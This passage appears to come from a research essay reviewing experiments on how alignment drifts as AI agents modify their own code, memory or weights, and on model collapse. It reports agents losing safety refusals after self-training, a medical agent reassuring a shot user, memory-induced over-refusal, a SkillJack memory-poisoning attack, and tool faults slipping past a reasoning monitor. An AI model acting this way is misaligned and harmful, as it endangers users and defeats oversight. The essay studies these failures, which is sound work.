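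A version's test score may also be a poor predictor of its successors' performance. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested how well the Darwin Gödel Machine's scores for an agent predicted the best result among that agent's descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.29. For their own system, which rates an agent by the pooled results of its whole family, it was 0.78. Both correlations are weighted toward agents with more test results, and without that weighting they are much closer, at 0.41 and 0.51.

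The Huxley-Gödel Machine also edits only the code around a frozen model. In its longest run, it raised the score on the full benchmark from 53.2% to 61.4% over 8,000 evaluations. Each evaluation is one agent attempting one task. The system's rule allows about N^0.6 agents after N evaluations, or roughly 220 in this run. Wang and colleagues measured no alignment property either. But if scores are a poor guide to the coding ability of later versions, they may also be a poor guide to those versions' goals, as with version 2 of the water program, which ran the pumps perfectly well.

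### Whether agents fix the mistakes they are shown

In the repair model, the recovery probability of a system that repairs itself should depend on whether seeing a mistake helps the system fix it. Rong He (2026) tested whether it does in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, using the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which usually picks a failure at random for an agent to work on.

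Of 145 modifications, 12 repaired the failure that had prompted them. About 16 would have done so if the choice of failure had made no difference. The test would have detected a ten-point advantage 96% of the time. The result may be partly because a separate model reads the failure and proposes a general improvement, while the agent that carries out the proposal never sees the failure. Three quite different failures led to the same proposal, a tool for editing a range of lines.

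Selection could explain why the scores rose so much, even though a typical edit repaired about seven tasks out of 58 and broke about six. In simulations where edits did no good on average, the best agent still reached a median score of 51%, because the archive let the system build on edits that happened to help. When each working version replaced its parent, the real system never scored above 23.3% in 80 attempts. The simulations took their settings from the same runs, so they don't confirm that selection caused the rise.

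The benchmark selects only for coding ability. If most edits are close to random, selection does not preserve an agent's honesty, which will change in whatever direction the edits move it.

Feedback worked better in some of He's controlled experiments, in which small models revised their own instructions. Showing Qwen3-4B the failure it was supposed to fix, instead of another failure of the same kind, raised the repair rate by 20 percentage points. The gain for Phi-4-mini was 7 points, which was not statistically significant. Even a successful repair did not reliably improve results on new questions.

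### Alignment over successive updates

Sahoo and colleagues measured drift after every cycle, but their SAHOO system revises its answers rather than retraining itself. An eight-billion-parameter model answers a question, a program scores the answer, and the model is then prompted to improve on it. The paper's equations represent the result as an improved model, but the model's weights do not change.

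In an experiment of up to 20 cycles on 189 tasks, the drift index rose at first and levelled off by the third to fifth cycle. It averaged between 0.32 and 0.35, depending on the type of task, which is below the limit of 0.44. A pull back toward the original values would produce this pattern, but the experiment also stopped any run whose index passed the limit, and that might produce it too. The experiment had no comparison group without safeguards. The index also measures distance from the model's first answer, so correcting a mistake counts as drift.

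The system broke no explicit rules in coding or mathematics, but it committed 170 violations on questions that tested truthfulness, and 91 of these were fabrications. The paper gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled down within the limit, 27.5% and 91.5%.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied changes to models' weights in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. In one experiment, a model invented coding tasks, tried to solve them and trained on the results for 200 steps. The training procedure stayed the same throughout. Every ten steps, the researchers tested how safely the model responded to a fixed set of harmful requests, and its safety declined fairly steadily. They also compared other models before and after training on data those models had generated, and every one became less safe. Unbiased noise would probably have made some of them safer, so the results look more like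 the steady bias in the drift model.

Nothing in the coding tasks rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests, so this kind of bias is not surprising. The experiment can't show where the decline would end. The safety score might level off well before reaching zero, its minimum.

Safety can also decline when the weights stay fixed and only the agent's memory changes. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent summarise lessons from its past work for three rounds. The share of harmful coding requests it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. They tested the agent only before the first round and after the last, so the whole decline could have happened in a single round. If the refusal rate instead fell by the same proportion each round, it fell by about 18% per round.

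The content of the memories matters as much as their number. In a 106-step experiment by Zhao and others, described by Pu and colleagues, memories of carrying out harmless tasks made a web-using agent more likely to take unsafe actions. Memories of refusing requests made it safer, but also made it refuse too many legitimate ones. In the Shao study, a medical agent had learned from its records that reassurance earned good feedback, and it suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot.

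### Comparing an updated agent with its twin

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared each self-updating agent with an otherwise identical agent that could not update, to separate safety failures caused by updating from those that would have happened anyway. The updating agent first worked through five ordinary office or household tasks, during which it could change its instructions, memory or tools, but not the model's weights. The experimenters then switched off updates and gave both agents five safety tests.

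The updated agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and their twins failed none, largely because a search program rewrote the tests up to five times to find cases where the updated agent failed and its twin did not. Across all the candidate tests, the updated agents failed 32% and the twins 24%. This comparison is more realistic, but the program was searching for failures there too, so neither percentage estimates the risk in ordinary use. Only the updated agent failed on 514 candidates, and only the twin failed on 242. Updating therefore made failures more common overall, but a single pair of runs would often have shown the opposite.

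Changes to tools had the highest failure rate in the selected tests, at 56%, compared with 37% to 39% for changes to memory and instructions. In one case, a tool that should have hidden sensitive details by default did so only on request. Das and colleagues also built a monitor that read one model's written reasoning. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only 55% of the failures that involved tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in the tool's code.

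Some updates make systems safer. Pu and colleagues report on ReSI, a method that accepts a new version only if it has become safer without getting much worse than the initial model at harmless requests. Four models went through one to three accepted rounds. Another method, SIGMA, improved safety in tests after a single round without reducing general ability. In a third experiment, a system revised both its skills and its own evaluation. When the experimenters removed the fixed reference points from the evaluation, almost every report passed one measure of quality. These results suggest that the direction of drift depends heavily on what the update procedure rewards and whether the evaluation standard stays fixed.

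Some errors in an agent's memory are hard to undo. Pu and colleagues describe an attack called SkillJack, in which an agent turns a planted false experience into a separately stored skill. Deleting the original record can leave the skill in place, so restoring the agent may require tracing everything it derived from that record.

### Training repeatedly on a model's own output

A company might train each new model partly on text that earlier models wrote. In 2024 a paper in *Nature* by Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to *model collapse*, in which models trained this way lose the rarer features of the original data and get worse over successive generations. Other work that year showed that the outcome depends on whether the old data is kept or replaced.

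The simplest case is linear regression. Suppose the true output is a weighted sum of d inputs plus random noise with variance σ², and somebody estimates the weights from T examples. If the inputs are independent standard normal variables and T is above d + 1, the expected squared error of the estimated weights is

V = σ²d/(T − d − 1).

The fitted model now produces T new outputs, again with noise, and a second model learns only from those. The second model inherits the first model's error and adds a new one of the same expected size. The errors are independent, so their expected squares add up, and after n rounds

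expected error = nV.

This is the drift model with a = 1 and no bias. With 10 inputs, 111 examples and a noise variance of 1, V is 0.1, so the expected error after a thousand rounds is 100.

Now suppose each round keeps all the earlier examples and adds T new outputs for the same inputs. In round i the new examples make up only 1/i of the data, so the new error enters the weights at 1/i of its full size. Its expected square is V/i², and the total is

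expected error = V(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < V × π²/6.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) proves that when data accumulate, the error never exceeds about 1.64V, or 0.164 in the example. Earlier work had shown that the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds when new data replace the old. The paper also mentions an intermediate policy that discards the old examples but generates more new ones each round. If round i uses i times as many examples as the first, it adds an error of about V/i.

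| Data used in round i | Error added | Total after 1,000 rounds | Total after a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| T new outputs only | V | 1,000V | 1,000,000V |
| i × T new outputs only | about V/i | about 7.5V | about 14.4V |
| All earlier data plus T new outputs | V/i² | 1.64V | 1.64V |

These are the same three sums that determined whether a system could survive infinitely many steps. Keeping the old data works by reducing the effect of each later round. It doesn't remove error that has already entered the model, and the millionth round has to train on a million times as much data as the first.

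Later results are more general. *Context Collapse* (2026) shows that if new data replace the old, the error in linear regression grows without limit with probability 1, not just on average. If the data accumulate, the expected error stays bounded even when the inputs vary from round to round.

*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) goes beyond linear models to study maximum likelihood, a standard method that picks the parameters under which the observed data are most probable. Under common assumptions, accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data shrinks toward zero. The number of samples needs to grow only as a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds. If it grew as the square of the logarithm, for example, going from a thousand rounds to a million would require four times as many samples. But the paper also constructs artificial cases that break the assumptions,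 in which collapse can happen arbitrarily fast.

These guarantees don't cover synthetic data that follow a wrong rule from the start. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), even a small share of such data prevents the error from falling as it should when the training set grows. The paper also calls this collapse, although the error does not grow without limit. In the drift model's terms, the bad data add a bias that more data of the same kind can't average away.

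### From lost accuracy to changed values

Collapse is a loss of accuracy, and Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* that it isn't necessarily a safety failure. A model could write duller prose in each generation and still refuse to help with a crime, or it could lose its honesty while keeping its full range of language. Old data would protect a value only if they contained good evidence of it.

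Some experiments have tracked properties closer to values. In one summarised by Pu and colleagues, image classifiers trained over ten generations of generated faces became less equally accurate across racial and age groups. In another, a language model writing news became more politically biased over three updates, and the increase was larger with synthetic data than with real data. The longest run they list is a 500-round simulation in which a system that served a minority badly lost users from that group, so it had less data about them and served them worse. Training for the worst-served group reduced the problem in that simulation.

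A model can also pass on a trait through generated data that seem unrelated to it. Gong and colleagues cite the 2025 *Subliminal Learning* experiments as evidence of this. In those experiments, a model with a preference for owls generated lists of numbers, and training a second model on those lists increased its preference for owls. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different base models. Successive versions of one AI system often share a base model, so an alignment error might pass between them even if a filter removed every suspicious sentence from the training data.

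The owl experiment shows transmission across one step, but not whether a trait would fade, persist or strengthen over a hundred. Gong and colleagues similarly note that several well-known studies of misaligned behaviour do not by themselves establish drift across updates. They also warn that finding the same fault in several descendants doesn't prove that one passed it to another, because all of them might have acquired it from the same source.

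### How many steps researchers have tested

| Study | What changed | What stayed fixed | Longest run | Errors in alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Agent's code | Weights, archive rules | 80 modifications, in a tree | Not measured |
| Wang and colleagues | Agent's code | Weights, search rules | Roughly 220 agents, in a tree | Not measured |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Prompts and answers | Weights | 20 cycles | Rose, then levelled off |
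| Shao and colleagues, self-training | Weights | Training procedure | 200 training steps | Grew |
| Shao and colleagues, coding memory | Stored lessons | Weights | 3 rounds | Grew |
| Das and colleagues | Instructions, memory or tools | Weights | 5 tasks with updates | More than in the twin |

Pu and colleagues list other runs of 15 self-edits, 40 rounds of experience and 100 search iterations, and stress that these units aren't comparable. The shortest run on their list, two cycles of a system called MASS, may be the most relevant, because the model updated its own weights and then helped to direct and evaluate the next round of training.

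None of these studies estimates a per-step risk. To do so, researchers would have to define an alignment failure in advance, test every version for it, and repeat the whole sequence many times. Suppose the 80 modifications of the Darwin Gödel Machine were independent trials and reviewers would have noticed any harmful change. By the rule of three, finding none rules out only risks above about 3.75% per step. A system with a risk that high would almost certainly fail within a thousand steps. The true risk may be far lower, but 80 trials are too few to show that.

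The experiments are better at showing that a problem exists than at predicting its size after a million steps. Shao and colleagues found that self-training can weaken safety within 200 steps. But extending their curve to a million steps would mean assuming that the training data, the model's ability and the developers' response all stayed the same. The formulas for model collapse apply to any number of rounds, but only because they describe a simple model whose correct answer is known.

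In the code-editing experiments, a single language model with frozen weights writes every version's changes, so any values in its weights stay the same from one version to the next. This probably limits drift, much as keeping the original data limits model collapse. Good results in these experiments are therefore weak evidence about a system that retrains its own weights.

The frozen model is also a shared source of faults, and no study here tests whether alignment failures at different steps are independent. The closest is a check by Rong He, who accounted for the shared history of modifications of the same parent. This barely changed the uncertainty in the results, but those results concerned repairs to coding tasks, not alignment failures. A direct test could follow Knight and Leveson's experiment on separately written programs. Researchers would start many copies of one agent, let each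 modify itself separately, and count how often several went wrong in the same way.

These studies also don't measure goals directly. They count refusals, unsafe actions, broken rules or changes in wording. Das and colleagues come a little closer by examining written reasoning. Updated agents overrode a safety boundary in 39% of the reasoning records, compared with 21% for their twins. But written reasoning is also behaviour, and it may not reveal a system's goals.

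A better approach is to test a system in situations where two possible goals call for different actions. Pu and colleagues cite an experiment by Langosco and others on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally sits at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, a trained agent still navigated well but often ran past it, which suggests it had learned to reach the end of the level. The agent didn't modify itself, and none of the self-modification studies described here repeats such a test after every update. An equivalent test for the water program would simulate a town with high pressure at the pumps and dry taps in two districts. Version 2 would have scored that town as a success, and the engineers could have found the error before version 3 shut any valves.
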